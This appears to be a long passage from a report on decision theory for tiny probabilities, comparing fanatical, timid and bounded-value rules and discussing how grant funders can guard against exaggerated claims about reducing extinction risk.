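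The general result uses three terms. A rule is *fanatical* if, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough finite payoff above the sure payoff. (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.) A rule is *timid* if, however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some slight drop that no increase in the payoff can make up for. A rule is *non-transitive* if it sometimes ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

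If a rule is not timid, then for some definition of a "slight" drop in probability, say 0.1 percent, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for the drop. We can start with any sure payoff, cut its probability by 0.1 percent, and raise the payoff until the new gamble is better than the old one. Repeating this about 27,600 times brings the probability down to one in a trillion. If the rule is transitive, this last gamble is better than the sure payoff. The same steps work for any starting payoff and any target probability, so the rule is fanatical. The proof doesn't use expected value, so rejecting expected value isn't enough to avoid the conclusion.

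### Where each rule stops

Someone who maximises expected value, with no upper limit on value, makes all 50,000 trades. So does someone who follows Buchak's theory of risk aversion, unless they set an upper limit on utility.

Someone who uses tail discounting with a cut-off of one in a million makes 13,808 trades and refuses the next one, whatever the devil offers. They have avoided fanaticism but still have about a 99.9999 percent chance of dying that night. Beckstead and Thomas argue against cut-offs in general that gambling on a probability just above the threshold is almost as objectionable as gambling on one just below it.

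A limit on value stops the trading much earlier. With the exponential formula from the last section and K set at 10 billion years, the best choice is to stop after 11 trades, with a 98.9 percent chance of 100 billion years. That seems far more sensible. But the twelfth trade has the same terms as the eleventh, and someone with this limit would refuse it even if the devil offered to multiply the years by a trillion instead of ten.

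State discounting is non-transitive and can rank Kosonen's three lottery tickets in a circle. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they think readers could fairly become more confident in it after seeing what the other options give up. A funder can't use a circular ranking to identify a best grant.

The other rules don't avoid the trilemma. A cost-benefit test that counts only people now alive caps the stake, so it is timid about anything larger. A price per basis point doesn't include the stake, so it can't rank gambles with different stakes. Discounting a claim because it is large changes the probability a funder assigns to it, but the trilemma arises once the probabilities are fixed.

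Timidity also has a drawback that is easy to miss when the payoffs are already enormous. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone offers to change the prize so that 99 of every 100 winning tickets save 10,000 people and the other saves 999. A second change raises the main prize to 100,000 people and lowers the rare one to 998. Each change saves ten times as many people in nearly all the winning cases and one fewer in the rest. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody.

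A timid funder who prefers the original raffle to this last one must reject at least one of the changes. With K at 10 billion lives, the funder rejects the tenth, preferring to save one more person on a single ticket than to raise the number saved from 1 trillion to 10 trillion on the other 99 tickets. I find that harder to accept than refusing the devil's twelfth trade, because accepting the tenth change wouldn't mean giving up a good chance of anything.

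### The case for fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the fanatical conclusion. In its main example, a donor has $2,000. The donor can give it to a malaria charity, which would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death, or to speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, this research might let infinitely many people live blissful lives. The chance that the donation brings this about could be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson thinks the research is still the better choice, and that it would also be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

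He knows this sounds implausible, but replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. These are clear mistakes, but they show only that people wrongly ignore chances of 1 percent. They are weak evidence that people are also wrong to ignore chances of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, which no experiment on human judgement can test.

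Wilkinson's next argument is a dilemma. It seems that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every outcome in both is multiplied by the same number, a principle he calls scale independence. Now suppose a funder thinks that some tiny chance of a prize, however large, is never worth more than a particular sure payoff. Either the same chance could be worth more than a smaller sure payoff, or it couldn't be worth more than any sure payoff.

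For a funder who limits value, the ranking of two options depends on scale. With the limit, K, at 10 billion lives, a 1 in a billion chance of saving 20 billion people is better than saving one person for certain. If both options would save 100 times as many people, saving 100 people for certain is better than a 1 in a billion chance of saving 2 trillion.

If a tiny chance of an astronomical good is never worth more than a guaranteed good, however small, there must be a sharp break somewhere between that chance and certainty. At the break, the funder ranks a chance of something trivial at least as high as an almost identical chance of an astronomical good. A funder who uses a cut-off is in this position, and in practice would need to know the probability with impossible precision.

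I think the second half of the dilemma is a serious objection to cut-offs. The first half is much less damaging to limits, since people often think it reasonable to be more careful when more is at stake. Bottomley and Williamson defend this kind of caution against Wilkinson in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2025). Wilkinson would answer that it makes sense for dollars but not for moral value, because the hundredth life saved is worth as much as the first. A funder who limits utility instead of value can agree that the lives are worth the same and still be less willing to stake a hundred of them than one.

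### What distant uncertainty does to a long shot

Wilkinson's strongest argument uses a principle that almost every decision theorist accepts, which is that we must prefer an option that *stochastically dominates* the alternative. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a half chance of $20 dominates a half chance of $10. By itself, the principle doesn't settle most choices between saving one life for certain and taking a long shot, because the certain option is more likely to do at least a little good and the long shot is more likely to do a lot.

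That changes when we count everything else in the world. Suppose that other good lives, elsewhere or in the past, add an unknown amount B to the total. A donor can add v lives for certain or take a chance p of adding V. Pick any level of total value. The sure option makes the difference between missing and reaching that level only if B falls short of it by at most v. The long shot makes the difference only if it succeeds and B falls short by at most V. So the long shot dominates if, at every level,

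P(B is short by at most v) < p × P(B is short by at most V).

If B is so uncertain that all the relevant shortfalls are about equally likely, the two probabilities are in the ratio of v to V, and the condition becomes v < pV, which is the expected-value rule. But if V is much larger than the spread of B, the right-hand side of the original condition barely changes as V rises further, and it can never exceed p.

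The table compares three long shots with saving one life for certain, assuming that B has a spread of a billion lives and that its probability falls exponentially on both sides of the middle.

| Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved | Which option dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 0.5 | Saving one life |
| 1 in a million | 2 million | 2 | The long shot |
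| 1 in 10 billion | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | Neither |

In this example, a long shot can dominate one sure life only if its chance of success is above about 1 in a billion, and 400 sure lives only if that chance is above about 400 in a billion. The shape of the uncertainty matters too. If B followed a bell curve, very low totals would be so rare that no long shot with a realistic prize could dominate the sure life at every level.

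Christian Tarsney builds a theory on this result in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020). According to Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the theory's only requirement on choices under risk is stochastic dominance. Given background uncertainty, people must then follow expected value in ordinary cases, but may choose either way when the chance is extremely small. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney estimates the uncertainty from how many inhabited planets the universe might contain, and concludes that people must follow expected value in many choices with chances of 1 in a billion, and probably far lower.

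The dominance theory comes closer than any fixed cut-off to what many people want from a rule, and nobody has to choose the threshold by feel. But it protects less against extreme gambles than it seems to. Russell points out that the theory ranks neither the extreme gamble nor the safe option as better, so a donor who gives everything to Pascal's mugger has made no mistake by its standard. The theory also requires people to care about the total value of the universe. Someone who cares only about the difference their own money makes has no background uncertainty to add, so dominance rarely determines which option they should choose.

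### The argument from ancient India

Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to argue against rejecting fanaticism. Suppose a donor thinks that some tiny chance of saving any number of people, however large, is no better than saving one person for sure. Suppose the donor is also very uncertain how valuable people's lives were in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists still have a lot to learn about. If that uncertainty is broad enough, the gamble dominates saving one person for sure, and the donor must prefer it.

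If the donor spent years studying the Indus Valley and found out exactly how good those lives were, the uncertainty would be gone. Whatever the research found, the donor would go back to thinking that the long shot is no better. So the donor already knows what they would conclude after learning more, but has to conclude the opposite until they do the research. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

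The argument assumes that adding a known amount of value to every outcome never changes the ranking of the options. Someone can reject that assumption, but then their choice between bednets and research may depend on how well life went in the Indus Valley, which they cannot affect.

Fanatics have the same problem too. Beckstead and Thomas show how a fanatic can construct a version of the St. Petersburg game. Fanaticism implies that for any prize, there is a second so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these chances is better than every prize it could award. Anyone who won would give up their winnings for another turn, no matter how much they had won.

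Russell uses two such games to answer Wilkinson. The games are independent, and the second pays slightly more than the first at every stage. The second stochastically dominates the first, so a fanatic must prefer it. But the second game will pay some finite prize, and the unplayed first game is better than any finite prize. So once the fanatic learns what the second game pays, they will wish they had chosen the first, whatever the prize is. The Indus Valley argument relies on the principle that we shouldn't prefer an option if we know that further information would change our minds. Together with stochastic dominance, that principle rules out fanaticism.

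This supports the general defence in Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024), which argues that the better moderate rules avoid some of the objections to them and that fanatics face the rest too. A fanatic could reply that Russell's example needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes, and accept the principle only for finite cases. But Wilkinson's example also uses infinitely many possible values for the Indus Valley, so a fanatic who makes that reply can't also rely on Wilkinson's argument.

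### Whether distant lives can drop out

The objection that a limit makes choices depend on distant galaxies has a similar weakness. It relies on the principle that we can ignore distant effects when they are the same for both options. Russell shows that this principle, though it seems obvious, can conflict with stochastic dominance.

Let W be the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives instead of dollars. Let X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one fewer life in every outcome. W is clearly better than either X or Y. If we can always ignore distant effects, then W here plus an identical W in another galaxy must be better than X here plus Y there.

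But one extra coin toss can link the results of X and Y. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. Each still has the probabilities it should, yet together they always create twice as many lives as W, the same total as two copies of W. So the principle has ranked one set of outcomes above an identical set.

A funder could keep the principle only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version still supports fanaticism. But the reason for believing the principle was that distant events never matter, and Russell has shown that they sometimes do.

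Russell also describes a way to limit value without letting distant lives affect local choices. The funder sets one limit on the value of what happens nearby and another on the value of what happens far away, then adds the two values together. Deaths in another galaxy then have no effect on the value of saving people here. But even an unlimited number of happy lives in another galaxy may not make up for a large loss in this one. I think many people would accept that, but they would need to say where one region ends and the next begins. Russell doesn't endorse any one view, and concludes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

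### Infinite payoffs

Fanaticism concerns finite goods, but it has consequences for infinite ones. A fanatic prefers a one in a trillion chance of some enormous but finite number of happy years to a guaranteed happy century. An infinite number of happy years is better still, so the fanatic must also prefer a one in a trillion chance of living happily forever to that century. The same reasoning works for any other chance above zero. Beckstead and Thomas call this preference infinity obsession.

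Suppose we also assume, plausibly, that when two options have the same outcome in one case, the comparison between them should depend only on the remaining cases. A fanatic must then always choose the option with the higher probability of an infinite payoff, even if the difference is only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the other option comes with a finite utopia. The fanatic can't avoid this by treating all chances of an infinite reward as equally good, because a higher chance of the same reward is plainly better.

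Pursuing infinite payoffs may do little damage in ordinary life. If an infinite payoff is possible, a long-lived and capable civilisation is probably the best way to reach it, and a fanatic who counts only finite lives wants such a civilisation too. But the reasons for ordinary choices become bizarre. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live until someone discovers how to make you immortal, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

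The two goals can also require different choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. They can build a utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve one. Fanatics would spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure would make them more confident that the search was hopeless, but they would stop only if they became completely certain, which might never happen. Rules that limit value avoid this if the limit also applies to infinite outcomes.

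### Small changes to middling probabilities

Most of these examples offer a choice between a sure thing and a tiny chance of something vast. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that real choices about catastrophe rarely look like that. Humanity has a middling chance of surviving AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and a grant changes that chance very slightly. An objection to staking a great deal on a tiny chance must also cover staking it on a tiny change in probability, or it won't apply to these real choices.

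Tarsney proves that no rule can fully satisfy this objection. Suppose a funder would always rather add one good life in every case than raise the probability of a better outcome by some small amount, however much better that outcome is. To keep the table short, let the small amount be 1 in 3. There are three equally likely cases, and each cell gives the number of good lives.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
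|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Option B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Option D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each row is the row above with one life added in every case and then four lives removed in one case. The funder thinks the sure extra life is worth more than avoiding a 1 in 3 chance of losing four, so they prefer B to A, C to B and D to C. But D is worse than A in every case. If the chance is one in a million instead, the same argument takes a million steps, starting with 1,000,001 lives in every case and ending with 1,000,000.

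The funder can avoid this only by accepting circular preferences or rejecting a claim that is even harder to reject, such as that the world can always be made slightly better. Tarsney allows that a circle a million steps long is less worrying than a short one, since nobody is likely to lead a funder all the way round it, but he still considers it a very serious problem.

Because rules that limit value never produce circular rankings, the proof implies that they must sometimes favour a tiny change in a middling probability over a large sure benefit. Suppose we apply the exponential formula to good lives, with K at 100 billion, and that there will be a trillion such lives if humanity survives and hardly any if it doesn't. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, a grant that lowers it by 1 in a billion is worth about as much as saving 1,000 people for certain, and if the risk is 1 percent,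 about as much as saving 10,000. When the starting point was certain, a 1 in a billion chance could be worth at most 100 lives.

As in the example of the utopia with doubtful records, helping people in a world that is already very good barely counts, but the grant moves the world from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. A funder who adopts a limit to keep tiny probabilities from dominating their decisions could therefore spend more on existential risk than they expected, and the safer the world already is, the more they could spend.

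Making the scale completely flat above some point would prevent this, but a trillion happy people and 10 trillion would then count the same. Tarsney finds that implausible, because it implies that improving an excellent world doesn't matter at all. He prefers a middle position, that reason requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. On this view, a person may have no preference between a sure good and an extreme long shot without thinking them equally good. His theory based on stochastic dominance is one version of this position.

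### Uncertainty about the rule itself

A reasonable funder might think limits on value are probably right but give unlimited expected value some chance of being correct. The funder might naturally treat this doubt like any other uncertainty and weight each rule's valuation by the probability that the rule is right. Beckstead and Thomas show that the funder then becomes fanatical, however small the chance given to unlimited expected value.

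Their argument assumes that every rule under consideration maximises the expected value of some utility function, and that the funder does the same. It also assumes that if no rule ranks A below B and at least one ranks A above B, the funder prefers A. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the funder's utility function is a weighted sum of the others:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

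where every weight is above zero. If one of these functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum. A small weight delays the problem but doesn't prevent it.

For example, suppose a funder is 70 percent confident in a limit with K at 10 billion, 25 percent confident in a cut-off of one in a million, and 5 percent confident in unlimited expected value. Someone offers a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of saving 10³⁰ people. The offer is worth a millionth of a life under the limit, nothing under the cut-off and 10¹⁴ lives under unlimited expected value. The weighted average is 5 trillion lives. If the funder's confidence in unlimited expected value fell from 5 percent to 5 in a billion, the average would still be 500,000 lives.

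Beckstead and Thomas think this could equally be a reason not to average across rules. A funder could instead follow the rule that seems most likely to be correct, which in the example is the limit. Another option is to take the median, the value with half the funder's confidence on either side, which in the example is a millionth of a life. A third is to drop the extremes, such as the highest and lowest 5 percent, before averaging, which removes unlimited expected value.

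These methods resist fanaticism by ignoring extreme recommendations from rules in which the funder has little confidence, much as a cut-off ignores improbable outcomes, and they have similar faults. If the funder's confidence in unlimited expected value rises from 5 percent to 6, one percentage point remains after trimming and the offer jumps from less than a millionth of a life to about a trillion lives. The median is much more stable because it doesn't jump until that confidence passes 50 percent. But it can treat two grants as equal when one rule ranks the first higher and no rule ranks the second higher, so the funder would need a tie-breaker.

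## How each rule responds to exaggerated claims

Most of the examples so far took the numbers in a gamble as given, but a real funder gets them from applicants, who may overstate them. Suppose two applicants describe the same project, in which a $1 million grant would lower the probability of human extinction by 1 in 100 million. One says that 8 billion lives are at stake, and the other says 10¹⁶. The second applicant may be honest, since 10¹⁶ is Bostrom's cautious estimate of future lives, but the larger number adds no evidence that the project works.

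### Raising the stake

The table shows the result of applying each rule to both versions of the grant. The figures were calculated for this report, not taken from the works it discusses. When a rule's result is a number of lives, the grant passes if it beats global health charities, which can save about 200 people with $1 million. The calculation for Karnofsky's adjustment assumes that the average action does no good and that the prior has a spread of 200 lives per $1 million.

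| Rule | Needed to pass | 8 billion lives at stake | 10¹⁶ lives at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 200 lives | 80 lives: fails | 100 million lives: passes |
| Karnofsky's adjustment | 200 lives | 69 lives: fails | 0.0004 of a life: fails |
| US cost-benefit test | $1 million of benefit | $33 million: passes | $33 million: passes |
| Funding bar (Sempere's loosest) | $3 billion per basis point or less | $10 billion: fails | $10 billion: fails |
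| State discounting, cut-off of 1 in a million | 200 lives | 0 lives: fails | 0 lives: fails |
| Tail discounting, same cut-off | 200 lives | 80 lives: fails | 100 million lives: passes |
| Bounded value, K = 10 billion | 200 lives | 55 lives: fails | 100 lives: fails |

Under plain expected value, the larger stake multiplies the grant's value by 1.25 million. A project that did less good than mosquito nets now appears to do 500,000 times as much good as the nets. Tail discounting doesn't prevent this, because the probability of extinction is too high for it to fall in the tail that the funder excludes.

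The other rules resist exaggeration well. Under bounded value, even an infinite stake would raise the grant's value to only 100 lives. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, the larger claim scores lower, provided the funder assumes that the error grows with the claim. If the funder's confidence in the claim instead falls in exact proportion as the claimed effect grows, as in the response that *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends, the two versions score the same.

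The cost-benefit test approves the grant whether or not the applicant exaggerates the stakes. The grant would break even with only a 1 in 3.3 billion chance of averting extinction, so the applicant has no need to exaggerate. A test can be unaffected by inflated stakes and still approve many poor projects.

### Raising the probability

Now suppose the applicant leaves the stake at 8 billion but overstates the chance of making a difference. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows how much the applicant has to exaggerate.

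| Rule | Probability needed to pass | Exaggeration needed |
|---|---|---|
| US cost-benefit test | 1 in 3.3 billion | None |
| Plain expected value or tail discounting | 1 in 40 million | 2.5 times |
| Funding bar of $3 billion per basis point | 1 in 30 million | 3.3 times |
| Bounded value | 1 in 28 million | 3.6 times |
| State discounting | 1 in a million | 100 times |
| Funding bar of $26.7 million | 1 in 267,000 | 375 times |
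| Funding bar of $5.4 million | 1 in 54,000 | 1,850 times |
| Karnofsky's adjustment, one rough estimate | None is high enough | Not possible |

Exaggerating the probability of success by less than four times gets the grant past several of these rules, including bounded value, although no stake, however large, could get it past that rule. Small exaggerations can multiply to that amount. If an applicant breaks the project's route to success into five steps and gives each a 40 percent chance when 30 percent would be fair, the overall probability is 4.2 times too high, even though each of the five numbers would look reasonable to a reviewer.

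Medicine offers some evidence of how estimates differ when the people making them have an interest in the result. BMJ's *Systematic bias found in cost-effectiveness studies sponsored by industry* reports on 5,877 analyses of treatments that worked better than the alternative but cost more. The extra cost per year of healthy life was a third lower in industry-funded studies, which makes a treatment look 1.5 times as good value. Part of the gap may arise because companies choose to study their most promising products. But applicants estimating an effect on extinction lack the trials and patient records that these analysts had.

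Under state discounting, an applicant has to exaggerate more to benefit, but the benefit comes all at once. The grant counts for nothing at a probability of 1 in 1.1 million and for 8,000 lives at 1 in a million, so an applicant whose honest figure falls just short has much to gain by rounding up.

The stricter funding bars do better, though an applicant can also meet them by understating the cost. If other donors pay for most of a project but the applicant credits its whole effect to one grant, the calculated cost per basis point falls even though the probability estimate stays the same.

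Karnofsky's adjustment looks unbeatable in the table because the funder assumes that the error is as large as the claim. Under that assumption, a single estimate can score at most 100 lives, which happens when the claim is 200. The applicant's best strategy is therefore to claim precision. A claim of 250 lives with an error of only 50 is adjusted to 235, which passes the required 200. Four independent estimates of 400 lives, each with an error of 400, would together just reach 200. So the funder has to judge for itself how uncertain an estimate is and whether supporting estimates are independent.

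Limiting the stake still prevents the largest exaggerations. If the baseline risk is 5 percent, an applicant can inflate a probability of 1 in 100 million by a factor of at most 5 million, whereas moving from 8 billion lives to Bostrom's 10⁵² inflates the stake by a factor of more than 10⁴². But with the stake limited, an applicant who wants more money has to exaggerate the probability, which is much harder to check than the world's population.

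### Bundling small grants

An organisation can get past the rule without overstating anything by combining grants that would each fail the cut-off. For example, it could submit a hundred grants like this one as a single $100 million programme. If their effects add up, the programme lowers the risk by 1 in a million, which just meets the cut-off.

The bundle still fails the comparison with global health at first, because it saves 8,000 people in expectation and $100 million of mosquito nets would save 20,000. But only the cut-off kept the stake out of the calculation. If the organisation now says that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the programme is worth 10 billion lives in expectation and passes easily, even though every probability is stated honestly.

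Bundling also allows worthless projects to be included. If half of the projects are twice as good as claimed, the other half can be worthless and the programme will still reach 1 in a million. The funder can't screen out the worthless projects by checking each one against the cut-off, because the good ones don't meet it either.

A funding bar is much less vulnerable because the bundle costs $10 billion per basis point, just as each grant did, so combining the grants gains nothing. A funder who compares the price of each project separately will also find the padding, if the estimates are reasonably good. Bounded value gives almost the same result as a funding bar here, because at these probabilities a hundred grants are worth a hundred times as much as one.

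### Honest estimates that are still too high

A funder who picks the most promising of several proposals will tend to overestimate it, even if every applicant is honest. The highest estimate often ranks first partly because its error happened to be upward. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse* and suspected that it helps explain why decision makers distrust the analyses they receive.

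In their simplest example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, all three options are worth zero. The estimates of their value are right on average and have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect a value of 0.85 and get zero.

The disappointment shrinks as the real differences between options grow, but more slowly than the original paper stated. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. If the true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are 3 apart, those figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The problem is therefore worst where errors are large compared with the real differences between projects, which fairly describes estimates of extinction risk.

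Suppose 100 applicants each have a project with a 1 in 100 million chance of averting extinction. When they estimate that chance, they are as likely to guess too high as too low, and about two thirds of their estimates are within a factor of three of the true value. The highest estimate will typically be about 16 times too high. About 14 projects will appear to meet the funding bar of $3 billion per basis point, though none does. If about two thirds of the estimates are only within a factor of ten, 30 projects will appear to meet the bar.

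Some of this selection happens before the funder sees a proposal. People who overestimate what a project can do are more likely to start it, spend years on it and ask for money.

Smith and Winkler correct for exaggeration by combining each estimate with a prior, as Karnofsky does. They describe this as "disciplined skepticism". It can change the ranking as well as the scores. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a claim of 3 with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 0.3, while a claim of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8, so the smaller claim ranks higher because it is better supported.

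A 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, by a co-author of a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst uses the whole set of estimates to judge how much the true values are likely to vary. The method works best when results eventually show how large the errors were. A funder of extinction-risk projects has to guess the size of the errors, and if the guess is too small, much of the optimizer's curse remains.

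### A sincere case from physics

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist who studies possible alternatives to quantum theory, makes an argument of this form in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), with no sign of bad faith. He supposes people may have about 30 years left to steer research in fundamental physics before AI takes over. If new physics would allow far more powerful computers, he would prefer people to discover it while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards.

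Kent gives his credence for each step: 10 percent that measurements beyond those of quantum theory are possible, 4 percent that they would make computers much more powerful in theory, and 1 percent that they would lead to a revolution in technology and AI in the medium term. A separate route, through new physical laws connected with consciousness, also ends at 1 percent. He expects many readers to find these figures high, but replies that thoughtful physicists disagree widely about the underlying questions and that scientists have always tended to be overconfident in the current theory.

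He then argues that credences 1,000 times smaller would still justify supporting the research because the impact would be so large, unless worries about Pascal's mugging turn out to require scaling that impact down very substantially. He says that anyone relying on expected lives first needs a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for rival hypotheses that would score as high or higher. He doesn't claim to have these and presents the argument as a programme for further work.

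To turn Kent's 1 percent into a difference-making probability, a funder also has to know how much a research programme would raise the chance that people make the discovery in time, and how much safer that would make the world. Kent gives neither figure. Suppose, generously, that a $1 million programme raises that chance by 10 percentage points and that an early discovery by people would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. With Kent's 1 percent, the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, at $10 million per basis point, which is better than Sempere's benchmark for AI safety research. With a credence 1,000 times smaller, it lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, the same reduction as the grant in the tables. On these assumptions, Kent's claim that the smaller credence would be enough holds under plain expected value with an enormous stake, but fails under a funding bar or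 a limit on value.

Kent also describes an older dispute in which he asked for caution. In 2000 he criticised official assessments of whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One bound on the probability was 2 in 100,000, which he pointed out allowed for 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, or very roughly 10¹³ if future people were counted. His objection holds without the larger figure. With K at 10 billion, a 2 in 100,000 chance of extinction can count for at most 200,000 lives, which is ample reason to demand a better safety case.

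### Budgets, refusals and opposing claims

A foundation can limit the damage from any one exaggeration without a formula for valuing grants, by deciding in advance how much to spend on each cause. If it sets aside $50 million for AI risk, an applicant who cites 10⁵² lives can take money from other AI projects but not from malaria prevention. Exaggeration can still affect the budgets themselves, because advocates for each cause will bring their largest numbers when those are set. Within each cause, the applicant with the most inflated probability still has an advantage.

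The incentive to exaggerate also depends on how the funder sets the budgets. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) describes how expert panels at large science funders had a reason to inflate the scores of applications in their own fields. The European Research Council avoided this from 2007 by dividing its budget among fields in proportion to the money applicants requested in each. Inflating scores then didn't increase a panel's budget, but attracting more applications did.

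A model by Adda and Ottaviani, described in the same overview, predicts that when budgets grow with demand, fields with less reliable reviewers get more money, because weak applicants have a better chance and more of them apply. If a field's reviewers were perfect, everyone who expected to fail would stay away. The budget would then shrink, so more people would expect to fail, until nobody applied. Proposals to reduce extinction risk are about as hard to judge as any, so a budget that grew with demand would give them more money because reviewers couldn't tell the good ones from the bad. A fixed sum avoids this problem.

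Another defence is to refuse certain claims as a matter of policy, since paying one claimant attracts others. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes this argument about blackmail. In its example, a blackmailer who tries to predict who will pay demands $1,000 from an agent called Fiona. She refuses, even though the letter has already arrived and the blackmailer has misjudged her, because an agent who paid would be "blackmailed more often" and lose more overall.

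This is a good reason not to pay Pascal's mugger, who seeks out people who pay. It applies less well to AI risk, because the danger doesn't depend on whether a foundation has a policy of paying to reduce it. But more funding does attract more applicants. Carnehl and colleagues report that when the US government increased research funding in 2009, applications rose by more than the budget and the success rate fell. A sensible policy would therefore refuse claims that come without evidence, whatever their size. Refusing every claim above a certain size would turn away muggers, but also the astronomers who wanted to look for asteroids.

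The funder might also hope that opposing claims cancel out. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" response, modelled on the rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager. They argue that ordinary decision theory allows someone to discount a tiny chance of a great reward if many other possibilities are symmetrical with it.

Opposing claims must cancel almost exactly to offset a very large stake. Suppose the grant has a 1 in 100 million chance of averting extinction and almost the same chance of causing it. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the grant still beats global health unless the two probabilities match to within about 1 part in 500,000. With 8 billion lives at stake, rough cancellation is enough. If the chance of harm is a tenth of the chance of success, the grant's expected benefit falls from 80 lives to 72, and if it is nine tenths,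 to 8. Opposing claims are therefore most useful to a funder who has already limited the stake.

### Checking the steps that can be checked

Economists have studied people who misreport to get resources, but little of this work concerns grants. Carnehl and colleagues note that grants have received much less attention from economists than patents and prizes, and most of the models they review are general ones that they adapt to research funding. No published model appears to deal with applicants who claim a tiny effect on the probability of a catastrophe, but the general models still help identify what a funder facing such claims lacks.

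In a scheme by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a funder announces a threshold and asks applicants to rate their own merit. If anyone claims to be above the threshold, the funder investigates the highest claim and awards the grant only if it is true. If nobody does, the funder picks a winner by lottery. Everyone reports honestly, because a false claim above the threshold would lead to an investigation and no grant. The scheme depends on investigators being able to discover everything the applicant knows, and on the applicant having relevant information that the reviewer lacks, but an applicant who claims a probability of "1 in 25 million" may have no better grounds for it than the reviewer.

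*Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) models applicants who can inflate their apparent merit at a cost. It finds that a funder often does better by choosing partly at random among applicants near the cut-off. With a sharp cut-off, a small exaggeration can turn certain rejection into certain success. If the chance of funding instead rises gradually with apparent merit, and no faster than the cost of exaggerating, nobody gains by exaggerating.

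Tiny probabilities are easy to inflate. Suppose the extra work and risk to reputation from each tenfold exaggeration offset a quarter of the grant's value to an applicant. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the funder would have to raise the chance of funding gradually from zero to one over a 10,000-fold range of claimed probabilities, for example from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. It would then be choosing partly by lottery among projects that differ 10,000-fold in merit. Li and Qiu's lottery loses little when the applicants near the cut-off are almost equally good, which isn't the case here.

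Some methods can elicit honest beliefs even when nobody can check the truth. The Bayesian truth serum, for example, rewards people for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Researchers used it in 2012 to ask psychologists about their own questionable research practices. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that it can't have rewarded honesty there, because the researchers expected one of its assumptions to fail. Even when such a method works, the optimizer's curse still affects the sincere beliefs it elicits.

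Checking the parts of a claim that produce results within a few years is more promising. Sempere recommends estimating intermediate outputs for this reason, and *A Model of Challenge Funds* (Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton, 2021) studies how requiring a proof of concept, such as a pilot, affects the quality of the projects that applicants develop. Bets can serve the same purpose. Kent has bet one case of wine against a colleague's hundred that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. The bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above about 1 percent, so it is weak support for his estimate of 10 percent, but it concerns a step that people will be able to check.

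Paying a grant in stages can improve its value as well as the honesty of the application. Suppose the 1 in 100 million is the product of a 1 percent chance that a safety method works, a 1 percent chance that AI developers then adopt it, and a 1 in 10,000 reduction in extinction risk if they do. The funder pays $100,000 for a pilot and the other $900,000 only if the method works. The expected cost falls from $1 million to $109,000, and the cost per basis point of risk reduction falls from $10 billion to about $1.1 billion. The grant now meets the loosest funding bar, though no one's estimates have changed. Over many such pilots, the funder also learns whether applicants who claim a 10 percent chance of success succeed about that often.

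No pilot can test the last number, the 1-in-10,000 reduction in risk, so an applicant who knows that reviewers will check the first two steps has good reason to exaggerate this one. The funder can respond by setting the number and using it for every project that aims at the same result. If the figure is wrong, the funder will spend too much or too little on AI safety as a whole. But it will still rank those projects correctly against one another, and no applicant can move ahead by claiming a larger reduction.
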